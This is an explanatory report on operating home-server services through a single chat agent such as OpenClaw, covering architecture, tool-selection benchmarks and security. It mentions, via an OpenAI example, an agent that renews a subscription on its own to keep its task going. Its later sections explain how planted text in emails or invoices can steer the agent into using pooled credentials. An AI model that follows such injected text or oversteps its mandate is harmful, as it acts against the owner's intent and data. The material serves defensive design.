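# Running many self-hosted services through one chat agent: convenience, security and concentration of control

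## What does it mean to put many self-hosted services behind one chat agent, and how does it work?

A self-hosted service is an application that a person or small group runs on a computer they control, instead of using a company's hosted version. The computer can be a spare desktop, a Raspberry Pi (a cheap computer about the size of a bank card) or a server rented by the month. Docker's *Why More People Are Taking Control of Their Digital Lives* mentions storing family photos and managing passwords as reasons to begin. Many owners then add more, and after some years they may have dozens of services, for documents, films, heating and lights, each with its own web page and login.

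Since early 2026, many of these owners have used an AI agent to operate all their services, sending it messages in Telegram or WhatsApp. The term "central agent" covers the language model that interprets the messages, the memory of earlier conversations, the credentials for the services, and the gateway. The gateway is a program that runs continuously, receives chat messages, passes them to the model and carries out the actions the model selects.

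### Why people self-host, and what they run

A central agent serves some of people's motives for self-hosting and works against others. Of the roughly 850 people who answered deployn's *Survey Results 2025* (2025), 46% gave privacy, independence from third parties or control over their data as their main motive, 31% gave fun or a hobby, and only 7% gave cost. The ranking depends a good deal on which answers a survey offers. In deployn's *Self-Hosted Survey 2024* (2024), which had no option for fun or independence, learning and privacy led with 35% each, and cost savings reached 16%. The largest of these surveys, Sholly's *2025 Self-Host User Survey Results* (2025), had 4,081 responses, and selfh.st's *Weekly Highlights* (2026) lists privacy, cost, convenience and flexibility as the common answers. All the respondents volunteered, so the figures describe keen hobbyists better than they describe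 everyone with a server at home.

In *A Model of Factors Influencing Continuance Intention and Actual Usage*, Hrgarek and Zlatolas (2025) surveyed 2,158 active self-hosters and modelled which motives predict the intention to keep self-hosting. Enjoyment, autonomy and usefulness were the strongest positive predictors. A central agent may make the services more useful, but it also takes over some of the tinkering that people enjoy and puts a new component between owners and the machines they wanted to control.

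As for what people run, deployn's 2024 survey of about 2,200 self-hosters gives shares for particular applications.

| Application | What it does | Share running it |
|---|---|---|
| Home Assistant | controls heating, lights and other devices | 54% |
| Jellyfin | plays films, series and music | 51% |
| Immich | stores and searches photos | 41% |
| Uptime Kuma | checks whether other services still respond | 41% |
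| Vaultwarden | stores passwords | 38% |
| Nextcloud | holds files, calendars and contacts | 35% |
| Paperless-ngx | archives and searches scanned documents | 34% |
| Any mail server | sends and receives email | 11% |

The number of services one person runs is harder to establish. Most self-hosters install applications as containers, packages that hold a program with everything it needs and keep it apart from other programs on the same machine. Linuxiac's *Self-Hosters Confirm It Again* reports that nearly nine in ten respondents to Sholly's survey use Docker for this. In *How many containers are you all running?*, posted in January 2026, slazer2au asked a self-hosting forum for its counts. A few people answered zero because they install their services without containers. The other answers ran from 1 to well over 100, many of them between 20 and 60. One service often needs several containers,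 though. One participant estimated that 100 containers make 30 to 50 services, so 20 to 60 containers would make roughly 7 to 30. A thread where people compare collections over-represents large ones, but 20 services still looks like an ordinary number for an enthusiast.

Self-hosted services do not fit together well because different teams develop them, as with Immich, Home Assistant and Paperless-ngx. Each project has its own screens, its own list of users and its own API (application programming interface), the set of requests that other programs can send it. To use an API, a program needs a credential, which is a password, API key or token that lets its holder act on the service within the permissions it carries. Shared-login software exists, but 45% of the respondents in deployn's 2025 survey chose "None" as their favourite authentication tool. A shared login mainly spares people from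 typing passwords, and a program still has to work with a different API for each service.

Glama's *homelab-ai* listing describes an open-source agent for home servers. Its developer writes there that Sonarr handles television series, Immich handles photos and Paperless handles scans, but an owner who wanted a language model to use them together had to write "custom glue per service", meaning code to connect each one. Central agents supply that code or let the model improvise it.

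### How the central agent became common

The OpenClaw project did the most to spread the idea. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released it in November 2025 as a weekend project called WhatsApp Relay. It soon became Clawd or Clawdbot, a pun on the name of Anthropic's model Claude. In late January 2026, after Anthropic's lawyers objected, Steinberger renamed it Moltbot and then, within days, OpenClaw. By then it had more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub and had drawn two million visitors in one week, according to Steinberger's announcement of the OpenClaw name. *Agents Unleashed* traces the sudden attention to a post on the technology forum Hacker News, and reports that Mac mini computers sold out as hobbyists looked for separate machines to run an agent day and night.

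In mid-February Steinberger joined OpenAI and, as Willison (2026) noted, planned to hand the project to an independent foundation. The foundation released version 2.0 on 30 August 2026. Rudolph (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, counts 933 contributors to that version and gives examples of the agent's use. In a simple one, the agent watches an inbox for emails from the children's school and sends a Telegram message when homework is due. In a wider one, a brother asks which iPad someone bought, and the agent finds the receipt in the email and sends him the answer.

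Other projects followed the same pattern. Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, connects to Telegram, Discord, Slack and WhatsApp. OpenAlternative's *Hermes Agent* entry lists it at about 240,000 stars. ZeroClaw combines an agent and more than 30 messaging channels in one program, according to OpenAlternative's *ZeroClaw* entry. Stars are bookmarks, so they indicate interest but not how many people gave an agent access to their home server.

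Connecting the services also became easier. A tool is a named operation that the model can request, such as "search documents" or "restart container". The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for offering a service's tools to AI applications, and a program that offers them is an MCP server. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) found 17,190 MCP servers with a declared code repository in the standard's registry in August 2026, 79% of all those listed. The registry's oldest record was eleven months old.

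### A household with 20 services

From here on, the example is a family of four. One parent, the owner, runs 20 services on a small server at home, and all four people use them. In 2025, 66% of deployn's survey respondents also hosted for family as well as themselves. The family reaches the server from outside only through a VPN, an encrypted private connection, as 26% of those respondents do.

Three properties of the services matter more here than their functions. Some services take in text that outsiders can write, some hold private data, and some can send data out of the house.

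| Services in the example household | Takes in outsiders' text | Holds private data | Can send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, shared calendar | yes | yes | yes |
| Document archive | yes | yes | no |
| Feed reader, saved web pages | yes | no | no |
| Photo library, file store, password manager, notes, household accounts, home automation, camera recorder, location history, backups to a local disk | no | yes | no |
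| Notification service, family website | no | no | yes |
| Media server, audiobook server, recipe book, uptime monitor | no | no | no |

Five services take in text from outsiders, 12 hold private data and 4 can send data out. Email and the shared calendar do all three. Anyone who knows the family's address can send a calendar invitation with a description, and the calendar can send invitations with any description to any address. The document archive takes in outsiders' text because the family scans invoices and letters that other people wrote. The table covers only ordinary use and leaves out indirect ways to move data. For instance, a bookmark tool that fetches any web address it receives could carry data out inside the address.

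In a prompt injection, someone places text in something the agent reads, such as an email or web page, and the model follows it as if it were the owner's instruction. Researchers measure how often this works by the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. The harm a successful attack can do depends on the blast radius, which is everything that can be read, changed or destroyed if one component is compromised or makes a mistake. The blast radius of the recipe book alone is limited to recipes, while the central agent's includes whatever the credentials for all 20 services allow.

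### The parts of the agent

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) divides OpenClaw into seven parts. Most of its rivals have similar parts under other names. The channels connect OpenClaw to chat apps, and the gateway passes messages between all the other parts. The agent runtime prepares the model's input, calls the model and handles its response. The memory consists of saved conversations and standing notes. The skills are text files that give the model instructions for a particular kind of task, and owners can download them from a public registry called ClawHub. The model provider runs the language model, which can be a company's model, such as Claude or GPT, or one on the owner's hardware. Local execution runs commands on the owner's machine.

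People easily confuse skills with tools. According to OpenClaw's website, tools are actions the model can call, skills teach it repeatable workflows, and plugins add new abilities to the software, including new tools and channels. A skill contains no credential and performs no action. The model reads its text, which the runtime treats as a trusted source of instructions.

*OpenClaw Architecture, Explained*, by ppaolo, describes the arrangement as a hub with spokes. One long-lived gateway runs on each host and holds every chat connection, according to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*. Once the owner approves the pairing, phones and other computers can join as "nodes" and give the agent access to their camera, screen or location. By default, the gateway accepts connections only from the machine it runs on.

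### The path of one request

Suppose the owner is on a train and types into Telegram, "Find the boiler invoice, put the service date in the calendar and turn the heating down." This request involves three services.

The message goes first to Telegram's servers and then to a channel adapter on the home server. The adapter only converts the message into a standard form with the sender, the text and any attachments. If the message were a voice note, software would transcribe it at this stage, before the model received it, according to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*.

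It then compares the sender with an allowlist. This is the first trust boundary on the route, a point where the system checks requests instead of simply trusting them. A homelab owner's page titled *OpenClaw* documents a real set-up whose allowlist has one entry, the owner's numeric Telegram ID. The check uses a rule written by the owner to decide who may give instructions, but it does not examine the instructions themselves. Someone holding the owner's unlocked phone passes, and so does anyone who exploits one of the flaws that researchers have reported in these checks.

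The gateway now identifies the message's conversation and queues the message, so that messages in the same conversation run one at a time. A private message from the owner normally joins one main conversation. Group chats get separate conversations, which keeps the contents of one from leaking into another, according to The Agent Stack's *OpenClaw Architecture*. The gateway follows its configuration to choose the destination, regardless of the message's meaning.

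Next the runtime assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read. A language model keeps nothing between calls, so each time the runtime must supply the standing instructions, the text of the loaded skills, the earlier conversation, the descriptions of the tools and, at the end, the new message. In the homelab with the single allowed sender, the fixed part of the context came to about 15,000 tokens (word fragments, the unit by which model companies charge) with the full set of tools, and about 4,500 after the owner cut the tools down to messaging and Home Assistant. Here again, the files and settings determine what the runtime includes.

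The model is the first part of the system to interpret the sentence. It has to map "the boiler invoice" to a search in the document archive, choose the search terms, and decide the order of the three jobs. If a company hosts the model, the whole context leaves the house at this step, and each later result that the model needs to read is sent out too. The homelab owner uses Mistral Small, which the French company Mistral AI runs on its own servers, so even a request to switch on a lamp goes to those servers and back.

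The model returns a tool call, a short piece of structured text with the name of a tool and the values to use. The model does not contact any service directly. The runtime intercepts the call and either carries it out or passes it to the gateway to run on the host. The owner can require an approval at this point, which pauses the agent until the owner confirms the action. Without an approval, the runtime acts on the call, and no component between the allowlist and the service checks whether the action makes sense.

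The document archive requires a credential, which the program that sends the request attaches, so the model need not see it. In the homelab, the password manager 1Password holds six secrets, and the operating system inserts them when the agent starts. One is for a service, Home Assistant, and the rest are for the Telegram bot, the allowlist, the gateway and two model providers. With 20 services, the same layout would hold about 25 secrets. Some projects advertise that they keep these secrets from the model. According to OpenAlternative's *IronClaw* entry, IronClaw keeps credentials "encrypted and invisible to the model at all times". This prevents the model from repeating a token in a reply or posting it somewhere, but it does not limit what the model can do with the token, because the program attaches it to any permitted call.

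The archive receives an ordinary API request. It checks that the token is valid and that its permissions cover the search, and it can reject the request if either check fails. Every call from the agent uses the same token, so the archive cannot distinguish between requests triggered by the owner, one of the children or a sentence in someone's email.

When the invoice comes back, the runtime adds its text to the context and calls the model again. The context now contains the heating firm's words as well as the owner's. Normally the invoice includes a date for the next service, which the model copies into its next tool call. A request in faint print for the household accounts would have reached the model by the same route. If the model followed that request, the runtime would receive a well-formed tool call like any other and, as Suwansathit and colleagues point out, would have no basis for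 telling it from one the owner intended.

For the calendar entry, the model chooses a title, a time of day and, if the family has several calendars, which of them to use. The owner did not say how far to turn down the heating, so the model has to choose that too. It might look up the current setting and lower it by two degrees. Like the calendar, Home Assistant carries out the request once it has accepted the token. Most of the convenience comes from leaving these small choices to the model, since the owner used to make them by opening three applications and filling in the fields.

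After the last result, the model writes a reply and the gateway sends it back through Telegram. Three sequential tool calls take four passes through the model, because each result has to go back to it. With 4,500 tokens of fixed context per pass, the one-sentence request uses about 18,000 tokens; with 15,000, it uses about 60,000. The cost rises more slowly than the token count because many providers charge less for text they have just processed. The homelab owner reports that about 97% of requests benefit from this.

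The conversation stays on disk. Agentway, an unofficial guide to OpenClaw, lists the memory update as the last step of the cycle, which also shortens the record when it grows too long. The text of the invoice can therefore be in the context next week, when the owner asks about something else.

### Shell, general token or named tools

Owners can connect the agent to a service in three main ways. The choice among them affects how much damage a failure or compromise could cause more than the choice of model or chat app does.

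The broadest form of access is a shell, the command line of the host machine. OpenClaw's local execution process runs with high privileges on the owner's computer. It can run commands inside a sandbox, a container that isolates them, and it runs all other commands with full access to files and processes. The owner doesn't have to set up anything for each service. To find the invoice, the model can write a command that queries the archive's API or searches the folder where the archive keeps its files. When the owner installs a twenty-first service, the model can read the manual and work out the commands. But this access also covers the databases, settings and stored tokens of all the services, because they are on the same disk. Before running a command, OpenClaw compares it with an allowlist and checks whether the owner has approved it. The comparison is based on the command's text, and the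 same command can be written in many ways.

A general API token gives the agent access to one service. The owner creates the token in the service's settings and stores it with the agent, and a skill or plugin describes the API to the model. Unless the service offers finer permissions, the token has the same rights as the account that created it. With a token from the owner's photo library account, for example, the agent can delete photos as well as view them. The long-lived access token that the homelab owner made for Home Assistant is a general token, although Home Assistant has separate settings for what it exposes to an assistant.

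The third option is to put a narrow set of named tools in front of the API, using an MCP server or a plugin. In Homelab-ai, the owner does this by adding a few lines to a settings file, giving the service's address, the token and a list of tools, each with a name, a description, an API path and the values it accepts. The example that Glama reproduces gives a service two tools, one to list items and one to fetch a single item by its number. The model can make no other requests to that service. If a document archive has tools for searching and reading documents but none for deleting them, the model cannot delete a document even if it misreads a request. This follows the principle of least privilege, which gives each component only the permissions its task needs.

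| Connection | Work for each service | What the model can request | Where the limit sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell on the host | none | any command the agent's account may run | command filter, approvals, sandbox |
| General API token | create and store a token, describe the API | anything the token's account may do | the service's own permission check |
| Named tools | choose or write each tool | the listed operations, with the listed values | the program that offers the tools |

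The last column of the table needs a caveat for named tools. The limit is usually in the program that offers them, and the token that program uses can still be broad. Someone who takes over the program gets the token with all its rights. Homelab-ai, for example, offers the model named tools, but its recommended installation gives the program access to the Docker socket, through which software can control every container on the machine. The instructions mark the socket as read-only, which protects the socket file from changes but doesn't stop commands from passing through it. An intruder in the program could therefore send commands to Docker directly, without using the named tools.

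Even a narrow tool can do harm. "Send email" is a single operation with three values, and it is one of the four ways data can leave the example household. In the census of the MCP registry, the median server had one star on GitHub and 7,156 servers had none, so an owner who downloads a ready-made server is often among the first outsiders to look at it. Writing the tools oneself avoids that but takes work. One MCP server for home use on Glama offers 72 tools for 26 services, close to three each, and at that rate the example household would need about 55 tools.

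In practice owners mix the options. Homelab-ai is designed to do so. Fixed rules handle simple repairs such as restarting a container, a small model gets a limited set of tools, and a larger model may edit files, with a backup and a log entry for every change. The homelab owner with the Telegram bot instead removed the agent's access to the shell, the browser and the scheduler, and left it the messaging tools and everything that Home Assistant offers. The reason given on the *OpenClaw* page is to save tokens and money, not to improve security, but removing the shell also improves security considerably, because a shell lets the model bypass the limits on its other connections. If the example household gave its agent carefully chosen tools for 19 services and a shell for the twentieth, the model could also reach the data of the other 19 through the shell.

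## What does the single interface save, and does the saving last as services are added?

A central agent can save its owner effort by reducing the number of interfaces to learn, handling several services in one request, cutting maintenance work, and letting people who would never open an admin panel use the services too. Most of the evidence for these gains comes from owners describing their own set-ups. The evidence on the drawbacks of each added service is better, because researchers have tested how models perform as the number of tools grows.

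### What owners report

In *How I built my own personal AI agent*, Lambert (2026) describes replacing many interfaces with one phone app, built in three weeks with the coding agent Claude Code. The app draws on a database, a personal wiki, a restricted area of a file store, news feeds and the logs of all the home servers. One screen shows the weather, events, news and server alerts, and a voice chat passes questions to Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models. Ordinary code collects the data and runs every function except the voice chat, so a conventional dashboard could provide most of the same overview. The chat also lets the user ask questions that no screen was designed to answer.

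A dashboard has more difficulty matching an agent on requests that involve several services. Without an agent, the owner would need three separate applications to handle the boiler request. In a thread titled *OpenClaw* on the forum of openHAB, another open-source home automation program, one participant asks an agent to send a message if the children turn on the television in the next three hours. The request combines home automation with messaging, and it is too short-lived to justify writing a rule.

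The most detailed account of maintenance is Android Authority's *I let Claude audit my messy Home Assistant setup*, from June 2026. The reviewer connected Claude to Home Assistant through an MCP server and asked it to audit every device. Claude found one television registered three times, an audio streamer registered four times, lamps not assigned to any room and a fan set up as a simple on/off switch. Within minutes, it also traced a faulty light automation to a missing setting, which the reviewer thinks would otherwise have taken hours. The MCP server could read states and switch devices but could not change the configuration, so Claude had to make its changes through Home Assistant's web pages in a browser. The editor's autocomplete scrambled the text Claude typed there, so it had to use a script to paste the text in.

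Other owners report similar savings with coding agents. Else (2026), in *AI made self-hosting fun again*, built a custom operating system image in half a day and estimates that it would have taken at least a week without AI. Rsgm (2026), in *My Homelab AI Dev Platform*, has an agent propose changes for approval and reports that this cut update work from a few hours to minutes. Both keep their server configuration as text files, which an agent can edit without credentials for email or photos. Else's routine updates rely on Renovate, a conventional program that watches for new versions. Much of the maintenance gain is therefore available without a central agent. However, a participant in the openHAB thread found an agent extremely helpful with some complex jobs, but more than once it broke things so badly that the clean-up made extra work.

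The evidence is thinnest for people who would never open an admin panel. Plain language does lower the barrier. A forum post, *Using Claude Code to manage your Home Assistant config is pretty amazing*, gives the example of asking for the porch light to come on when the garage door opens after sunset. In the example household, the other three people could ask for a document or a film in the same way without learning where it is stored. But these accounts all come from people who already run servers and are describing their own use, not a partner's or a child's. Family members also can't use the agent until they are added to its allowlist, which may contain only the owner's Telegram ID.

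Each of these reports comes from a single user. None of the writers describes timing the same job with and without an agent, and the "hours" and the "week" are guesses at how long the work would have taken without one. People are also more likely to write about a project that succeeded. The accounts show that such savings occur, but not how large they are for an ordinary owner.

### The arithmetic of connections

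Only the saving in connecting services can be worked out with simple arithmetic. Suppose the owner uses three chat clients: a phone assistant, a desktop program and a coding agent. If every client needs its own connection to each of 20 services, that takes 3 × 20 = 60 connections. If all the clients and services use one protocol, each needs a single adapter, for a total of 3 + 20 = 23. A twenty-first service adds three connections without the shared protocol but one adapter with it, so the gap widens as services are added. *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (2026) attributes this change to MCP. Partee, Stevens and colleagues, who wrote the paper, work for Arcade.dev, a company that runs a gateway between agents and tools.

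A household with one central agent has only one client, however, so it would need 20 connections without the protocol and 21 adapters with it. For this owner, the protocol saves work only because other people have already written the adapters, and the saving depends on the quality of those adapters. Counting adapters also leaves out the work that each new service adds under any protocol, because the owner still has to create a credential, choose the tools and keep the service up to date. Else also notes that every additional service is another thing to maintain.

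### Why every tool takes up context

The model's context sets a different kind of limit. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The agent's software asks each connected MCP server for its list of tools and receives each tool's name, description and input schema, which formally specifies the values the tool accepts. The software then sends this text to the model with the user's request. The model has only this text and the request to choose a tool and fill in its values, and it needs the descriptions again at every pass.

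Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that the descriptions of 58 tools from five servers used about 55,000 tokens before the conversation began. At that rate, about 950 tokens per tool, the example household's roughly 55 tools would use about 52,000 tokens, and 300 tools would use about 284,000.

The number of tokens per tool varies widely, though. In Anthropic's set, the 11 tools for the chat service Slack took about 1,900 tokens each and the 35 for GitHub about 740. Arcade's catalogue of roughly 8,200 tools averages only about 215. At that average, the household's tools would take about 12,000 tokens and 300 tools about 64,000. The number of services is therefore a poor guide to token use unless the owner also knows how long the tool descriptions are.

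The dollar cost can be small because repeated text is discounted. Partee and colleagues give list prices for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna of $0.20 per million new input tokens and $0.02 per million repeated ones. The boiler request took four passes. With 52,000 tokens of descriptions, the first pass would cost about 1 cent and the other three about 0.3 cents together. With 284,000 tokens, the total would be about 7 cents, which is little for one request but adds up for an agent that checks something every few minutes.

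Long tool lists also cause delay and mistakes. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) tested the model Qwen3-MAX with unusually long descriptions of tools for managing a cloud provider's networks. The model took more than 100 seconds to produce a tool call with 120 tools loaded, and more than 200 seconds with 180. As the list grew, the share of requests in which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19%.

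Agents find it harder to choose between similar tools. Anthropic says the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and giving it the wrong values, especially when tools have similar names, such as "notification-send-user" and "notification-send-channel". A household with many services will have similar tools because email, the document archive, the file store, the notes and the saved web pages all need a search tool. A boiler invoice could be in three of these places.

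Models sometimes choose the wrong tool for reasons other than crowding. *Looking Is Not Picking* (2026) examined such errors by measuring attention, the weight that a model gives to each part of its input. The correct tool's description had received the most attention in 80% of the failures, compared with 21% expected by chance. Moving or repeating that description in the prompt fixed at most 23% of the failures, while adjustments inside the model fixed 59% to 91%. The models were fairly small, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. An owner who runs a model of that size at home may gain more from switching to a better model than from tidying the list of tools.

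### How older models coped with more tools

In *HumanMCP*, Laddha, Changbencharoen and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the number of tools. They had language models write requests for about 2,800 tools from 308 MCP servers, in the style of five kinds of user from novice to expert. They then gave three models 500 of these requests, each with one correct tool among 10, 50 or 100.

| Model | 10 tools | 50 tools | 100 tools |
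|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.2% | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 97.8% | 91.9% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98.4% | 93.6% | 88.2% |

All three models lost about 10 percentage points between 10 and 100 tools. Gemini lost less than one more point by 500 tools, but fell to 65% at 2,000. These small, inexpensive models are now several generations old, so the figures are historical.

Each request in that test needed one tool. *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) set 95 everyday tasks, such as analysing a spreadsheet or searching for tickets, that usually needed several. The agent had to find them among 527 tools on 70 servers. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 79% of the tasks, GPT-5 completed 53%, and most of the 12 models completed between 30% and 50%. Failures to find the right tool caused nearly half of the errors. Another language model judged the results and agreed with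 human judges only about 80% of the time, so small differences between the models mean little.

*ETOM* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the difficulties a household would face. Its 2,375 tools include groups that do the same job, and its tasks have five levels, from those with a single obvious tool to requests that no tool can fulfil. With the same search method, GPT-4.1 chose correctly in 70% of the cases with an obvious tool, but in only 49% where several tools seemed to fit. On tasks that needed a sequence of tools, it scored 83 out of 100 when the tools belonged to one server and 55 when they were spread over several. The score combines the share of needed tools that the model chose with the share of its choices that were needed. These models therefore did badly at working across services, which is the benefit a dashboard can least replace.

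### Searching for tools on demand

Most current designs avoid the long list by letting the model search for tools. In Anthropic's version, the context starts with a search tool of about 500 tokens and, optionally, the agent's three to five most-used tools. When the model needs another tool, it writes a query, which the software compares with every tool's name and description. The software then adds the full descriptions of the three to five best matches to the context, and the model calls one of them. In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, this reduced the starting context from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. Anthropic's *tool search* documentation says that the feature is usually on by default and that the model chooses tools less accurately once more than 30 to 50 are loaded at once. The example household's 55 tools exceed that range.

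Search also recovered accuracy in Anthropic's internal tests in 2025, raising the success rate of Opus 4 from 49% to 74% and of the newer Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. But the quality of the search matters. In the HumanMCP test with 2,000 tools, searching by meaning raised Gemini's accuracy from 65% to 76%, while ranking tools by keyword matches lowered it to 59%.

Tests of late-2026 commercial models suggest that long tool lists have become less of a problem. Partee and colleagues gave agents office tasks across services such as Gmail, Slack and Google Drive, with either a fixed list of 100 tools or search over the same 100. With GPT-5.6-luna, agents completed 273 of 327 sessions with the list and 276 with search. With Claude Sonnet 5, they completed 76 and 74 of 81. Search reduced the total bill across both models by 13.6% but did not increase task completion. Arcade sells the search system,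 which makes the lack of improvement more credible. How the tools are arranged may still matter with larger sets. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tested GPT-5.6-Luna with growing numbers of tools, and performance held up better when they were sorted by function than when they were in a flat list.

Smaller open models still gain a good deal. Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, tested three that fit on a single machine with 121 GB of memory, so a well-equipped owner could run comparable models at home. The 119 tasks used 42 tools on 12 simulated services, including chat, files, a calendar and server logs. In one arrangement, the model saw all the tools and called them one at a time; in the other, it searched for tools, then wrote a short script that called several and returned only the final result.

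| Model | Success, all tools loaded | Tokens per task | Success, search and scripts | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86% | 26,602 | 99% | 4,362 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 87% | 16,779 | 89% | 5,112 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 36% | 74,608 | 56% | 7,553 |

The improvement in success was statistically clear for Qwen and Nemotron but not for Gemma. Rai changed two things at once, so the improvement cannot be attributed to search alone. Scripts help on their own because they keep intermediate results from filling the context. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), scripts raised Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy from 81% to 96% on chains of 2 to 20 calls.

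The scripts require extra work from whoever writes the adapters. When Rai removed the notes that describe what each tool returns, Gemma's success rate fell by 23 percentage points and Nemotron's by 40, while Qwen's hardly changed. These experiments compare agent designs with each other, not with a person using a dashboard, so they don't test the owners' claims about saved time.

Searching for tools adds at least one step, and the search-and-load design in *Dynamic ReAct* (Gaurav, Akarsh and colleagues, 2025) adds at least two calls. Partee and colleagues found that search increased the input by a median of 22% on short lookups with 8 to 37 tools. On longer tasks, searching once used less input than a fixed list of tools, but searching three times used about a third more. They estimate that a fixed list uses less input when there are fewer than about 25 to 28 tools.

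*The 99% Success Paradox* (Repantis, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains why search helps so little in a small collection by comparing it with a random draw. Suppose three tools out of 20 are relevant and the search returns ten. The chance that ten random tools include none of the three is (10 × 9 × 8) / (20 × 19 × 18), or about 11%, so a random draw finds at least one relevant tool 89% of the time. With 300 tools, the same draw finds one only about 10% of the time, so a good search can help much more.

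A more serious problem is that the model can't use a tool that the search fails to return. In *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models*, Mudunuri, Wan and colleagues (2026) searched 121 tools in under a tenth of a second. The top three results included at least one relevant tool for 97% of the requests, but on average they contained only 60% of the relevant tools, and the top ten contained 91%. Missing tools matter most when a request involves several services. Gaurav and colleagues searched with a request to collect Twitter mentions in a Google Sheets table and got only Twitter tools. In the household, a search for "boiler invoice" could return the archive's tools and miss the calendar's.

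The remedy is to have the model split the request and search for each part, which current models usually manage. In tests by Partee and colleagues with GPT-5.6-luna, the first search call returned every necessary tool in 304 of 327 sessions, and most misses came from how the model divided the task. The owner's tool descriptions also affect the results. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026), which describes a system used at PayPal, warns that searches may systematically overlook poorly described tools. A tool that the owner wrote in a hurry and named "query2" is likely to be missed.

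The saving can therefore last well beyond 20 services, as long as the agent searches for its tools and someone keeps the tool descriptions clear. The starting context then stays almost the same size as services are added. However, the agent becomes more likely to miss a tool or choose the wrong one of two similar tools, and the owner may notice only when a request goes wrong.

### Where a dashboard, a script or the service's own app is better

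For frequent, simple actions, the agent is often the slower choice. The participant in the openHAB thread with the most experience of agents found a well-designed dashboard much quicker for the information and switches that people use most, and voice assistants quicker still. The participant's own agents were generally slower and less reliable than either. Even the best combination in Rai's tests took a median of 3.6 seconds per task, while switching on a lamp from a dashboard takes one tap.

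Reliability matters more as use increases. For a family that makes 20 requests a day, a 99% success rate means one failure every five days, and an 86% rate means almost three a day. Rai's tasks were harder than switching on a lamp, so simple commands should fail less often, but people expect a light switch to work every time.

An owner who already knows which setting to change also gains little. The Android Authority reviewer found it faster to make such changes by hand than to have Claude click through Home Assistant's pages. The service's own app is better when people need to look before they decide. Someone choosing 12 photos for a calendar can scan hundreds of thumbnails in Immich faster than they could describe the right ones in a chat.

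Recurring jobs suit fixed rules and scripts, which do the same thing each time and use no tokens. The openHAB participant would leave only temporary jobs to an agent, and sees watching the doors and windows during a holiday as borderline, since a family that goes away every year might as well write a rule for it. An agent can still help write the rule. Else, for example, used AI to put together the automation that now builds and deploys updates. Claude repaired a light automation for the Android Authority reviewer, and that automation runs inside Home Assistant without a model.

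## How do pooled credentials enlarge what an attacker or a mistake can reach?

If an attacker directs a central agent or its model makes a mistake, the damage can extend to every service for which the agent holds a credential. A light automation inside Home Assistant doesn't have that reach. The owner can work out the agent's reach in advance from the credentials they have pooled, although the chance of an attack or a mistake depends on the model and the attacker.

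### How text can borrow a credential

Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, points out that a typical credential works from any machine and for anything it permits. This matters even without an attacker, because a service will accept a valid token whatever the reason for the request. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it so the invoice work can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to enter into a contract.

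The agent's requests come from a model that reads the owner's words and everyone else's in one context. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that models cannot reliably use an instruction's source to judge how much weight it deserves. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Language models have no such separation, and ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's view that prompt injection may therefore never be fully preventable in the same way.

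Operating systems run untrusted programs with fewer rights than the system's own core. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for similar protections in coding agents and found few. The model's output runs with the user's full authority, whether the model was following the user, a tool result or a downloaded skill.

Anyone who can write text that the agent reads may be able to use its credentials without stealing them. The NCSC advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools.

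### The confused deputy

Programmers met a form of this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and choose a file for its debugging notes. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its home directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there. That directory also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging notes. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the notes replaced the billing records.

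The customer could not have overwritten that file directly. Hardy explains that the compiler acted with two kinds of authority, its own and the customer's, and could not specify which it was using. A check on file names would have needed an update for every new sensitive file. Hardy's remedy is a capability, a single object that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. Customers would give the compiler a capability for their own file, but they would have none to give for the billing records.

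Hardy also observes that the compiler's code was correct when Tymshare's programmers wrote it and became wrong only when the company added the extra permission. The same can happen with a central agent. An agent that can only summarise a news feed can do little harm. If the owner later adds a token for the household accounts, a planted sentence in an article could lead the agent to open them, even though the feed reader has not changed.

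A program can become a confused deputy without an attacker. Red Hat, a software company, warns of MCP servers that use their broad privileges to do things for users who lack permission to do them. Suppose the owner of the example household adds the children to the allowlist. A child's question about pocket money could then lead the agent to open the household accounts with the owner's token, even though the child has no login there.

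Language models are harder to protect than the compiler was, because outsiders can influence an agent through any text in its context, not just a file name. The NCSC therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the agency recommends reducing the impact of attacks as well as their likelihood, and suggests not using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

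### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

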